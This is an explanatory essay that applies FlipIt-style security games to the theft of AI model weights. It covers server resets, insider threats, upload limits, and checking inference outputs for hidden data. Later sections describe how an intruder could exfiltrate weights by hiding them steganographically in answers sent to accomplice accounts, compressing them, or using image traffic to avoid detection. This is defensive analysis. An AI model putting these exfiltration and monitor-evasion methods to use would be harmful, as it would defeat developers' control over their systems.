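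*BG-FlipIn* (October 2025) models a defender who doesn't know what kind of insider it has, only the probability of each kind. A malicious insider steals for their own gain, a corrupt one steals because the attacker pays, and an inadvertent one leaks by mistake, for instance by falling for a phishing email. The attacker and the defender play the periodic game, while the insider takes a fraction s of whatever the defender controls, up to some maximum.

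If resets are cheap enough compared with takeovers, the defender's equilibrium benefit is

1 − s − k0/k1

In the earlier example, a reset subtracts a week of control from the company's benefit, and a takeover subtracts a week and a half from the attacker's. An insider who steals a fifth of what the company controls reduces the company's benefit from 0.33 to 0.13. The company still resets every three weeks, but the attacker now moves every 3.6 weeks instead of every 4.5. If the insider steals a third, the company's benefit is zero.

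In the paper's model, a defender facing a malicious insider can be better off when resets cost more. The defender then controls the resource less of the time, so stealing may no longer be worth the insider's effort. This is a side effect of the model and a poor reason to make resets more costly in practice.

The paper recommends that the defender use a single strategy based on the probability of each type of insider, instead of guessing the insider's type. However, in the equilibrium the insider chooses one level of theft to suit an average of the three motives, as if insiders didn't know their own motives.

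The numerical evidence for the recommended strategy is also weak. In simulations of a cloud system that estimates the state of a physical process, the defender's total benefit over 36 runs was 8.7 with this strategy and 5.3 with strategies that guessed the insider's type correctly a quarter of the time. But under the paper's formulas, with the costs used in these runs, the defender resets every 2 units of time under either approach. Only the attacker behaves differently, moving every 10 units when the defender uses the recommended strategy and usually every 2.5 when the defender guesses. The improvement therefore comes from the attacker moving less often, which the defender cannot bring about.

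### Ten copies or ten pieces

An AI developer that stores a full copy of a model's weights on each of several servers is in the position of the OR defender. If each of n servers is compromised with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each server has a 5 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 14 percent with three servers, 40 percent with ten and 64 percent with twenty. Removing unneeded copies therefore improves security, and unlike a reset, it doesn't have to be repeated.

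If the developer instead divides the weights so that a thief needs all n parts, the chance that every server is compromised is q^n. For ten servers at 5 percent each, this is about 1 in 10 trillion.

That number is far too low, because ten servers in one company are never fully independent. They may run the same software with the same flaw, or accept the same administrator's password. Suppose a single event has a 1 percent chance of exposing all ten servers at once. The risk with ten full copies rises only from 40 to 41 percent, but the risk with ten pieces rises from 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 100, almost all of it from the shared weakness. A developer that splits its weights should therefore focus on keeping the servers separate, with different administrators and, where possible, different software.

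The calculation for pieces also depends on the period that q covers. Under the AND rule the attacker must hold all ten servers at the same moment, but a thief can copy one piece this year and another the next. If each piece has a 5 percent chance of being stolen each year and the developer never changes the pieces, the chance that a thief has all ten after ten years is about 1 in 9,000.

When each server holds a full copy of the weights, the FlipThem advice to reset all the servers together also loses most of its benefit. Synchronized resets increase the time when every server is clean, but they don't shorten any particular break-in, and a thief may need only one break-in long enough to copy the file.

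An insider is one of the most likely causes of a shared failure. If an engineer can open all ten pieces as part of the job, the split doesn't prevent theft by that engineer, or by anyone who has bribed them or stolen their password.

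## What changes when one stolen copy is permanent

An engineer who can open all ten pieces needs to copy them only once. The payoff that van Dijk and colleagues gave FlipIt rewards only time in control, so it doesn't account for such a theft. Later versions, including *BG-FlipIn* in October 2025, mostly kept this payoff. The theft of weights is closer to the one-time attacks with an immediate benefit that Laszka and colleagues left out, such as a wire transfer from a hijacked bank account.

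No published paper appears to apply FlipIt to model weights. The closest is probably *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which describes a security game where an intruder with full control of an inference server tries to smuggle out the weights. The large size of the weights favors the defender. The calculations that follow therefore use the published rules and payoffs of FlipIt and its successors, except that a thief who obtains a complete copy receives a single payoff and keeps the copy permanently.

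### Whether anyone can undo a theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that once the public can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. That passage is about weights that developers publish on purpose. A thief might keep only one copy, on a drive that the police could in principle seize, but the developer would have no way of knowing whether there was another.

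RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked "irreversibly". It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Besides the weights, RAND said, a thief needs the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to infer it from the weights. The thief also needs enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). By comparison, training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. These figures are old, but they show how much of the expense a thief avoids.

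AI developers' policies focus on preventing theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers of the most capable models make a strong argument that stolen weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic expects making that argument to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

Google is more willing to accept some risk of theft in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It recommends a lower security level for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks than for models that speed up AI research, partly because automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage after a theft. It warns that the theft of a research-accelerating model could have long-lasting consequences. Adaptation makes a stolen copy less harmful, but the thief still has it, so it is fair to model theft as giving the thief a permanent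 copy, though perhaps not as causing permanent harm.

### If copying takes no time

A takeover in FlipIt is instant, so suppose copying the weights is too. In the earlier example with a reset every three weeks, the attacker moves every four and a half weeks in equilibrium, and the company controls the server two thirds of the time. But if the server holds model weights, the attacker has a copy after the first takeover, which comes at a random point in the first four and a half weeks, after 16 days on average.

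The company could reset every day or every minute without changing the date the weights are first stolen, because a reset in FlipIt doesn't prevent the next takeover.

The drop-out threshold also disappears, because frequent resets reduce the value of a takeover in FlipIt but not the value of a stolen copy. If a copy is worth V to the thief, in the same units as k1, one takeover earns V − k1, so the attack is worthwhile whenever V is greater than k1, however often the company resets.

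Each reset costs the company k0 and has no effect on the theft, so for this purpose the best reset rate is zero. The company should spend the money on making takeovers more expensive or less likely to work.

### If an attack takes time

Real thefts take time, so a reset can interrupt one in progress. Let the attack time be the time from an attack's start until a complete copy has left the company's control, and let F(s) be the probability that an attack finishes within time s. As in Laszka and colleagues' game, the attacker starts immediately after each reset and loses any unfinished attack at the next one.

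Each attack then has a probability F(δ) of finishing before the next reset. If the attacks are independent, the chance that the weights are still secret after n reset periods is (1 − F(δ))^n. A time t contains t/δ periods, so

chance of no theft by time t = (1 − F(δ))^(t/δ) = exp(−ht)

where

h(δ) = −ln(1 − F(δ))/δ

This h is the theft hazard. A hazard of 0.01 per day means a chance of about 1 percent each day that the first copy gets out, if none has already. (The formula for the chance is exact at the moment of each reset and approximate in between.)

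The hazard can also be written in a way that explains when resets help. Let r(s) be the rate at which attacks succeed once they have been under way for a time s. Then

h(δ) = (1/δ) ∫₀^δ r(s) ds

so the theft hazard is the average success rate over the first δ of an attack. Resets keep every attack young. They reduce the hazard only if young attacks are less likely to succeed in the next hour than old ones.

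With exponential attack times, an attack that has been running for days is no more likely to succeed in the next hour than one that has just begun. If the average attack time is m, then 1 − F(δ) = exp(−δ/m), and the hazard is 1/m for every reset period. In the earlier example with 10-day attacks, resets every 5.3 days held the attacker's control share to 22 percent, and daily resets would cut it to 5 percent. But if the attacker can copy the weights on gaining control, the first copy gets out after 10 days on average under either schedule, or with no resets at all.

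But an exponential attack time means that an intruder who has been at work for a month is no closer to success than one who started this morning. This assumption makes the equations easy to solve, but it is implausible for a theft that requires several steps. If every attack takes at least some minimum time, resetting at shorter intervals prevents theft completely. If an attack takes a fixed time d and then an exponential time with average m, the hazard is (δ − d)/(mδ) when the reset period δ is longer than d, and zero otherwise.

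A theft in two steps, such as breaking in and then copying the file, falls between these cases. Suppose each step takes an exponentially distributed time with an average of 10 days. The chance that an attack is unfinished after a time δ is (1 + δ/10)exp(−δ/10), so

h(δ) = 1/10 − ln(1 + δ/10)/δ

The table gives the theft hazard per day for four kinds of attack, all with the same average attack time of 20 days.

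| Attack time | Reset every 30 days | Reset every 7 days | Reset every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Fixed 5 days, then exponential | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Two exponential steps of 10 days | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Usually slow, but one in five very quick | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.172 |

The two-step attack takes an average of 22 days to steal the first copy with monthly resets, 42 days with weekly resets and 213 days with daily ones. Daily resets therefore delay the theft by about half a year, but an attacker who keeps trying still has an 82 percent chance of getting a copy within a year. To bring that down to 10 percent, the company would have to reset about every 83 minutes.

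Resets work better against attacks with more steps. When the reset period is much shorter than the average time a step takes, halving it halves the hazard of a two-step attack and cuts the hazard of a three-step attack to a quarter. This is a reason to put several independent barriers in front of the weights, but only if each reset sends the intruder back to the first barrier.

### Progress that survives a reset

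An intruder may instead resume where the last attack stopped. *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, a set of slides from Sandia (Mitchell, 2016), models attacks that can pause and resume while the defender keeps changing the system's configuration. After each change, the attacker has to plant new malware, which the defender may detect. Mitchell assumed that detection ends the attack, so the probability of success is the chance that an exploit is available multiplied by the chance that every piece of malware goes undetected.

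Suppose an exploit always works, the theft needs 28 days of access in total, and the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each piece of malware. If the defender resets the system every 28 days, the attacker needs one piece of malware and succeeds 95 percent of the time. With weekly resets, the attacker needs four pieces and succeeds 81 percent of the time. With daily resets, the attacker needs 28 pieces and succeeds 24 percent of the time. Frequent resets can therefore make theft much less likely without erasing any of the attacker's progress, as long as the attacker has to take a new risk after each one.

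This is useful only if detection stops the attack. A criminal may give up for fear of arrest, but an intelligence service that wants a particular model might send another team.

### When resets make theft more likely

In the last row of the table, resets increase the hazard. One attack in five takes an average of one day to succeed, and the rest take an average of about 25 days. With no resets, the first copy gets out after 20 days on average. Daily resets shorten this to less than 6 days.

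Each reset gives the attacker another chance to succeed quickly. An attacker who is still trying after a week is almost certainly on the slow route, and a reset ends that attempt and starts one that might be quick. This happens only if the resets themselves create the new chances. For example, a rebuilt server might come online before its firewall rules have loaded, or an administrator might mistype a setting while issuing new credentials. If one in five rebuilds includes a mistake that leaves an opening, a company that rebuilds every day creates one or two openings a week.

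The calculation is different if the quick route depends on something a reset doesn't change. An attacker who already knows of a software flaw will get in quickly after every reset, while one who doesn't will be slow every time, so more frequent resets give the slow attacker no new chances at the quick route.

The five recorded exfiltration times that Farhang and Grossklags found don't show which kind of attack is more common. They range from 2 days to 2 months, which would fit a mixture of quick and slow attacks. But they come from different intruders and different victims, so the spread might be irrelevant to repeated attacks on one company. Before resetting more often, a developer would do better to test whether its own rebuilds leave openings, and to automate the rebuilds if they do.

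### What it takes to deter a thief

Resets can also prevent theft by making the attacker give up. Suppose the attacker pays k1 to start each attack. An attack finishes before the next reset with probability F(δ) and then brings a copy worth V, so attacking pays only if

F(δ) > k1/V

The attacker faces the same choice after every failure, so it should either keep trying until an attack succeeds or never start. An attacker who keeps trying needs 1/F(δ) attempts on average, and the expected profit is V − k1/F(δ).

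Take a copy that is worth 1,000 times as much as an attack costs. A thief who valued GPT-4 at its reported training cost and spent $78,000 on each attack would be in this position. If attack times are exponential with an average of 30 days, the attacker gives up only when

1 − exp(−δ/30) < 1/1,000

which means a reset at least every 43 minutes. That is about 33 resets a day. Bowers and colleagues estimated that an administrator could restore a virtual machine in a couple of minutes, so even at that speed the server would be offline for about 5 percent of the time, not counting the time to load the weights.

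Resetting less often than every 43 minutes costs the thief little. With daily resets, the thief needs about 31 attempts on average and spends 3 percent of what the copy is worth. If attack times are exponential, the hazard is the same for every reset period, so these resets don't delay the theft either. The company has to choose between resetting every 43 minutes and not resetting at all, because no schedule in between reduces the risk.

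The required reset period is almost exactly the average attack time multiplied by k1/V, so it is inversely proportional to the copy's value. If a government valued the copy at 100,000 times the cost of an attack, resets would be needed every 26 seconds.

Again, deterrence is much easier if the theft can't happen quickly. If theft still takes 30 days on average but requires two steps averaging 15 days each, a reset every 16 hours is enough. If every attack takes at least five days, a reset every five days is enough, however much the thief values the copy. A developer therefore gains far more from imposing a reliable minimum time on theft than from doubling the cost of each attack, which would only lengthen the required reset interval from 43 minutes to 86.

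These figures also assume that the attacker pays for each attempt. Jones and colleagues included a running cost for as long as an attack lasts. If that is the only cost and attack times are exponentially distributed, the attacker needs 30 days of work on average however often the company resets, so resets don't make the theft more expensive.

### What a reset reveals about theft

In the version of FlipIt with a button and a light, a player who moves finds out whether the opponent had control. This is all the defender needs to know about an attacker who wants control, but it doesn't reveal whether a thief who had control finished copying the weights.

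The two-step attack shows how little the defender can infer. Suppose that breaking in takes 10 days on average, copying the weights takes another 10, and the company inspects and resets the server after a week. The attacker will still be trying to get in with a probability of 50 percent, be inside but not finished with a probability of 35 percent, and have a complete copy with a probability of 16 percent. (The figures are rounded.)

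If thieves stay on the server after copying the weights, there is a 31 percent chance that an intruder found by the inspection has already taken a copy. But a thief who has the weights has a good reason to delete the malware and leave. If thieves always do that, an intruder found on the server has not finished, and the reset has probably come in time. A clean server is then the worse sign, because there is a 24 percent chance that the thief has already taken a copy and left. FlipIt's attacker has no reason to leave voluntarily, so finding nobody in control is always good news for its defender.

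Resetting a server by reinstalling it may also erase any record of when an attacker compromised it, as Laszka and colleagues note. A company that rebuilds the server holding its weights should first save the logs and an image of the disk, and it should keep separate records of how much data left the network.

Without such records, the company becomes less sure over time that its weights are still secret, even if every reset finds nothing. With weekly resets and a constant two-step attack, the chance that the weights are still secret after 90 days is about 11 percent. The company also can't learn from past attacks, as the defenders in Zheng and colleagues' game do. A defender who is sure that a theft has happened can use that knowledge only to protect the next model.

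### Duels and other games with one decisive success

Game theorists studied contests decided by a single success long before they studied FlipIt. Laszka and colleagues mention that work on games of timing goes back to the Cold War. A standard example is the silent duel, in which two people walk towards each other, each with one bullet. Their aim improves as they get closer. The guns are silent, so neither knows whether the other has already fired and missed.

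If the chance of a hit rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the walk, the best strategy is to hold fire for the first third and then shoot at a random moment. The probability density of the shot is 1/(4t³), where t is the fraction of the walk completed, so half of all shots come before t = 0.45. A duelist who always fired at the same point would lose to an opponent who fired a moment earlier.

In the silent duel, unlike in FlipIt, one hit ends the game and the loser can't win anything back. A model of weight theft needs both features. The duel might describe an attacker with a single secret software flaw to exploit, who can use it now or wait for a better model and risk the developer fixing the flaw. But a duelist's bullet can remove the opponent for good, while a reset only makes the attacker start again, and most attackers have more than one attempt. The duel's results on when to use a single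 shot therefore don't show how often a company should reset its servers.

A closer equivalent comes from research on moving target defenses by Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues (2016), including Marten van Dijk, who had worked on FlipIt. *Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games* represents such a defense as a series of states, one of which is a win for the attacker. At each time step, a move by either player can change the state with some probability. The paper concentrates on the attacker's first arrival in the winning state, because an attacker who gets there can launch a successful attack. The first arrival is also what matters for theft.

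Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the risk:

chance that the attacker wins within T steps ≤ Tπ

Here π is the fraction of time the attacker would spend in the winning state in the long run. Maleki and colleagues call −log₂ π the security capacity. For example, a defense with a capacity of 20 gives the attacker at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the winning state within 1,024 steps. In this model the defender can still push the attacker out of the winning state, which isn't possible after a theft, but this difference doesn't affect the chance of reaching that state for the first time.

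It does affect π, though, and this can make the limit misleading. One of their examples is a server that hides by changing its network address. Suppose there are 65,536 possible addresses, and at each step the attacker has a 50 percent chance of testing one. If the server moves at half of the steps, the theorem limits the attacker's chance of finding it within 1,000 steps to 1.5 percent. If it moves at only one step in 20, the limit rises to 15 percent. The true chance is about 0.8 percent in both cases, since the attacker tests about 500 of the 65,536 addresses. The limit rises because an attacker who has found a slow-moving server stays in the winning state for longer. Maleki and colleagues expected the limit to be close to the true chance whenever it was small, but when the server moves at one step in 20, the limit is 20 times too high.

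Moving the server often therefore does little to delay the attacker's first success in this example. An attacker testing addresses needs about 32,768 tests on average to find a server that never moves, and only twice as many to find one that moves after every test.

The defense works much better when the attacker has to know the locations of several targets at the same time. According to Maleki and colleagues' formulas, if successes are rare, a defender who moves twice as often halves the rate of first successes when the attacker needs two targets and cuts it to a quarter when the attacker needs three. The proportions are the same for thefts with two and three steps, again because a move by the defender can undo only progress that the attacker has already made.

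Maleki and colleagues also studied layered defenses, in which the attacker can work on each layer only while in the winning state of the one before it. In their small three-layer example, the transition probabilities imply that an attacker would need 23 steps on average to get through a single layer. Getting through all three took an average of 14,257 steps in simulations, because the defender kept changing the outer layers while the attacker worked on the inner ones.

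### What resets still protect

A developer keeps training new models, so losing one doesn't end the contest. An intruder who stays in the system can take each new model on the day it arrives. Suppose a company puts a new model on its servers every 90 days, and attack times are exponential with an average of 30 days. If the company resets the servers just before the new weights arrive, the attacker has to break in again and gets the copy 30 days later on average. The model also has a 5 percent chance of staying secret until its successor is ready. This single reset works as well as resetting every day, because more resets don't change the chance that an attacker who is still outside breaks in on a given day. If attacks took several steps, the company would benefit from further resets.

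This defense of resets is sound, but a theft can also make it easier for others to match the next model. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with access to a model's weights can learn some of the innovations that went into it. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so this knowledge could save a competitor years of work. And if the next model is just the old one with more training, a thief who has the old one already has most of the new one.

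Resets also help against an attacker who wants to change the weights instead of copying them. Both Google and Anthropic treat unauthorized modification as a danger in its own right. Thiergart (2025), a leader of a task force on protecting US AI developers, argued in the talk *Security* that sabotage would remain a threat even if China had equally good models and no longer needed to steal any. FlipIt suits this problem much better than it suits theft. Someone who has altered a model on a server benefits for as long as the altered version is running, and a reset that loads verified weights from a clean backup ends the benefit. The developer can then use FlipIt's results to decide how often to reset, but should be cautious because it has to guess the attacker's costs.

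But the reset has to restore a version from before the tampering. If someone corrupts the training data and nobody notices for a month, a month of saved snapshots may contain the damage, and the company has to repeat the lost training. Regular resets can't recover lost time, and Thiergart was particularly worried about subtle sabotage that gradually slows a developer down, and about an attack at a critical moment from which the developer might never catch up.

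A third objection is that permanent loss isn't unique to AI models. FlipIt's inventors wrote about stolen cryptographic keys, and changing a decryption key doesn't make already exposed messages secret again. If the game still works for keys, perhaps it should work for weights.

A new key limits what the next theft can expose. Suppose a thief steals whatever key is in use about once a year, at random times, and records all the encrypted messages. If the company changes its key once a year and destroys the old one, the thief will eventually read 63 percent of the messages. If it changes the key every month, the figure is 8 percent. Exposed messages stay exposed in both cases, but each stolen key opens only the messages sent while it was in use. Weights can't be divided by date like this, because the first complete copy contains the whole model.

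Some keys have the same weakness as weights. *ACE-GF* (2025) describes a system that derives all of a user's keys from one root secret, which it stores in encrypted form. Changing the password re-encrypts the same root secret, which keeps out anyone who hasn't yet obtained that secret. But someone who has obtained it, or who kept an old encrypted copy and the old password, can still derive every key. FlipIt would be a misleading model of changing that password, just as it is of resetting a server that holds weights, because neither one changes the secret itself. A developer can't replace a model's weights with unrelated numbers and still have the same model, but *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to change the stored weights at intervals without changing what the model computes, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together.

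## Slow transfer: upload limits and interrupted theft, 2024 to 2026

Resets protect weights best when theft is slow, and the size of the weights gives the developer a way to slow it. An intruder who controls an inference server still has to get the weights out of the data center. Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that they can leave only physically, for example on a hard drive, or over the internet connection. A terabyte of weights takes only a minute or two to send over a fast connection, but it takes at least ten days if a device that the intruder doesn't control limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day.

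This minimum differs from the one in the previous section, where the thief had to start over after a reset. Here a reset only pauses the transfer, because the thief keeps any data already stolen.

### A cap on outgoing data

The best-known version of the idea is *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. If all of a model's answers over its working life took up less space than its weights, the developer could set a lifetime limit on outgoing data that let every answer out but prevented a complete copy of the weights from leaving.

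Greenblatt tested this with a guess about GPT-6, then far in the future. He assumed that GPT-4's weights took up a terabyte and that each new generation would be ten times larger, so GPT-6's weights would take up 100 terabytes. He also assumed that the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, the books would take up 1,600 terabytes, 16 times as much as the weights. At one bit per token, they would take up 100 terabytes, the same as the weights, and at a tenth of a bit per token, they would take up 10 terabytes.

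To get that low, the developer would keep a copy of a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, on each side of the limit. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so only the corrections have to cross. In an experiment with small models, Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit seemed unlikely without further measures. Greenblatt, who said he wasn't a security expert, put the chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building at about 25 percent, and the chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense at about 60 percent.

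His main uncertainty was how much text a model would generate. He argued that a developer expecting to generate far more text than it had trained on would do better to spend more on training. His argument now looks too optimistic for a widely used model. In *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model also takes up about a terabyte. An upload limit that leaves room for customers' text would therefore delay a thief by about one day.

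That day is a worst case, because the thief would have to use the whole connection, and somebody would notice that customers were getting no answers. A thief can keep going for longer by using only the spare capacity that the developer leaves for busy periods, plus whatever can pass as normal traffic. A company with ten data centers can also set a lower upload limit at each. This helps if the thief has broken into one of them, but a thief inside all ten can send a different part of the weights from each.

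The developer can tighten the limit by compressing the model's answers before sending them. For ordinary chat, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues reduced the text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything, so a theft that would have taken one day would take ten. When they asked the model to rewrite its answers to math and coding problems as briefly as possible, the text shrank to about 3 percent of its size, which would stretch the same theft to roughly a month. They also had a small model outside the limit ask a large one inside it ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits had to leave. This fixed between 7 and 72 percent of the small model's mistakes that the large one could have avoided, depending on the test, and the team said it wasn't ready for real use.

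### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The company said it could block suspicious traffic when it saw unusual bandwidth use. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed. Setting the limits had also forced the company to learn what data was leaving its internal systems and why.

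In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed these controls first among ten notable measures for protecting weights. It said they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but did not give the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

The upload limits were still on the list in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the next report on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic had redacted caveats about six of the ten measures without saying which six. It also expected weights to become a more attractive target, because its other precautions, such as stricter checks on customers, make it harder to get the same capabilities in other ways.

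### Checking the answers

Any upload limit, however low, has to let answers to customers through. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues call this output the one channel that a company can't easily restrict. An intruder on the inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers and send them to an accomplice posing as a customer. Karvonen had earlier proposed a filter that flags text to which a reference model assigns a low probability, but a capable attacker can keep the text ordinary enough to pass.

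The team's paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, relies on the fact that a model's answers are less random than they look. A model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The computer makes each draw using numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and get nearly the same answer. Tiny rounding differences between runs leave about 2 percent of the tokens undetermined.

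In the paper's security game, the attacker controls the inference server and has an accomplice outside. The attacker receives a seed and a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and then writes an answer. A checker called the warden compares this answer with what the model should have produced. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses. Otherwise the accomplice reads the answer and has to reconstruct the whole string. A checking rule is (α, ε)-secure if

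- it flags an honest answer with a probability of at most α, and
- the attacker's chance of winning is at most ε higher than the chance of guessing the string, which is 2^−n.

The main theorem limits the attacker by counting answers. Suppose the warden accepts at most τ bits of unexplained variation per token. An answer of ℓ tokens then has at most 2^(ℓτ) acceptable forms, so

ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1)/2^n

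The attacker therefore has almost no chance of success until the answers total about n/τ tokens. This holds for any method of hiding the data, because the number of possible forms a message can take limits how much information it can carry.

If the accomplice doesn't know the seed, and under some further assumptions, the limit is roughly the share of undetermined tokens times the bits each can carry. With 2 percent undetermined and two choices for each, that is 0.02 bits per token. An unchecked token from a vocabulary of 130,000 can carry 17 bits. The team warned that this version is simplified and that an attacker might find prompts that leave more tokens undetermined.

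They tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For each token, they counted the alternatives that the warden would have accepted, which limits how much any attacker could hide there. For the largest model, the limit was less than 0.5 percent of the information in the traffic. A thief who wanted to go unnoticed would therefore need at least 200 times as long. At a terabyte of text a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one.

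The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate of fewer than 1 in 100, but its list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000. A service that sends out a terabyte a day, at two bytes per token, would get 5 billion false alarms a day at the first rate and 50 million at the second. Either way, the developer would have to look for patterns across users or servers instead of investigating single tokens. The team left the choice of method to the developer.

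The guarantee also depends on several conditions:

- The intruder has no other way out, such as the timing of messages or physical access.
- The server that repeats the calculations is honest, even though the inference server isn't.
- A log that nobody can secretly alter records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which answers the developer will check.
- Every outgoing answer belongs to an incoming request.

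The second condition is the hardest to meet, since whoever broke into the inference server will try to break into the verification server too. But the verification server can be slower and much more isolated, because no customer is waiting for it. It also needs less hardware, because it only has to check a random sample of the traffic, and checking a finished text takes a single pass, which uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as generating the text.

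Verification works against a thief who wants to stay hidden, but the developer still needs an upload limit. A thief who doesn't mind being caught can send data as fast as the connection allows, unless the developer holds back each answer until it has passed the check.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported building a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began attaching digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault.

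### How long a hidden transfer takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long a thief would need if nobody checked the answers in this way. If M is the size of the weights, c the factor by which the thief can shrink them, and b the amount the thief can hide in outgoing data each day, the transfer takes

T = M/(cb) days

If the defender has a probability p of noticing the thief on any given day, the thief gets the whole file out with probability

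(1 − p)^T

The paper assumes a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3,600 gigabytes. The thief controls 200,000 customer accounts, each of which receives ten pages of text and one image a day, and can use a tenth of that data. This makes b about 31 gigabytes a day, or 0.6 gigabytes with text alone. The paper also assumes a detection chance of 0.1 percent a day, and the last column of the table shows the results for 2 percent.

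| What the accounts receive | Size of stolen file | Days needed | Chance of success, p = 0.1% | Chance of success, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | full | 6,000 | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| Text | 1/32 | 188 | 83% | 2% |
| Text and images | full | 118 | 89% | 9% |
| Text and images | 1/32 | 3.7 | 99.6% | 93% |

At a detection chance of 0.1 percent, compressing the file hardly matters to a thief who can use images, because the full transfer would probably succeed anyway. At 2 percent, compression changes the likely outcome from failure to success. The use of images matters even more than compression, so a developer could gain a lot by producing images and speech on separate machines and letting the servers that hold the language model send out only text.

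Brown and colleagues reported that a thief could compress the weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss, which cuts the estimated time for the theft from months to days. A thief can accept more damage to the weights than a company that serves customers with them. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (2024), an earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, had reported compression of up to 16 times.

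The lower figure has better support. It comes from a model of 1.5 billion weights, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent after compression. Doubling the compression lowered the score to 48.4 percent, still well above the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing. The evidence for 100 times is that the compressed weights of a much larger model stayed numerically close to the originals, but the team didn't fully test whether that model still worked. They also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, so a developer shouldn't rely on the full size of its file to slow a theft.

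The formula also treats p as fixed, however much the thief sends. If that were true, a thief should always send as fast as possible, since a shorter transfer leaves fewer days in which to be caught. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more activity might raise the risk of detection. Upload limits and verification work largely by raising that risk, so a realistic p would increase with the transfer rate, from a small value for very slow transfers to close to 1 for very fast ones.

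### Resets and the time in control

Brown and colleagues' thief breaks in once and stays. If the defender resets the servers, the thief can send data only while in control of them, but what has already left stays outside. The transfer continues from the same point when the thief gets back in. Over a long period the thief sends b gigabytes for every day in control, so the theft takes about

T = M/(b × attacker's control share)

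Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the control share for FlipIt, which is the fraction of time a player controls the resource. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the thief can send 20 gigabytes a day, the theft needs 50 days of access. If the thief breaks in every 28 days and the company resets every 7, the thief's control share in the periodic game is 7/(2 × 28) = 1/8, and the theft takes 400 days. If the company resets every three and a half days, the theft takes 800 days.

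| Days between resets | Thief's control share | Days to send all the weights | Break-ins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| 28 | 1/2 | 100 | 4 |
| 14 | 1/4 | 200 | 7 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 400 | 14 |
| 3.5 | 1/16 | 800 | 29 |
| 1 | 1/56 | 2,800 | 100 |

When copying took no time, resets didn't delay a thief with exponentially distributed attack times. But if those attacks average 10 days and the thief also needs 50 days of access, resets every 5.3 days limit the thief's share of control to 22 percent and extend the theft to about 220 days. Daily resets extend it to more than 1,000 days. So when the transfer is slow, FlipIt's results about control also apply to theft.

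The same is true of its warnings. If resets are regular, a last-move attacker is in control almost all the time and needs little more than 50 days to finish the transfer. If resets are random and come every three weeks on average, that attacker would, with the costs used earlier, be in control 48 percent of the time and need about 104 days.

Halving the upload limit b delays the thief exactly as much as resetting twice as often, so the better choice is whichever disrupts the company less. A lower upload limit involves no downtime, but it may force the company to compress its answers or turn away customers. Some resets cause little disruption. Anthropic, for instance, makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which shortens how long a stolen login is useful but doesn't remove malware from a server.

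Resets make the theft take longer but don't add to the number of days on which the thief sends data, so their effect on detection depends on what the company can see. If the company has a 1 percent chance of noticing the thief on each day of sending, the thief succeeds 61 percent of the time with or without resets. If it has the same chance every day, including days when the thief sends nothing, perhaps because the accomplice's accounts look suspicious even when idle, weekly resets reduce the thief's chance of success to about 2 percent. The thief also risks detection each time they break back in. With the 5 percent chance of detection per break-in from the earlier malware example, a thief who needs 14 break-ins completes them all undetected 49 percent of the time, and one who needs 29 does so 23 percent of the time.

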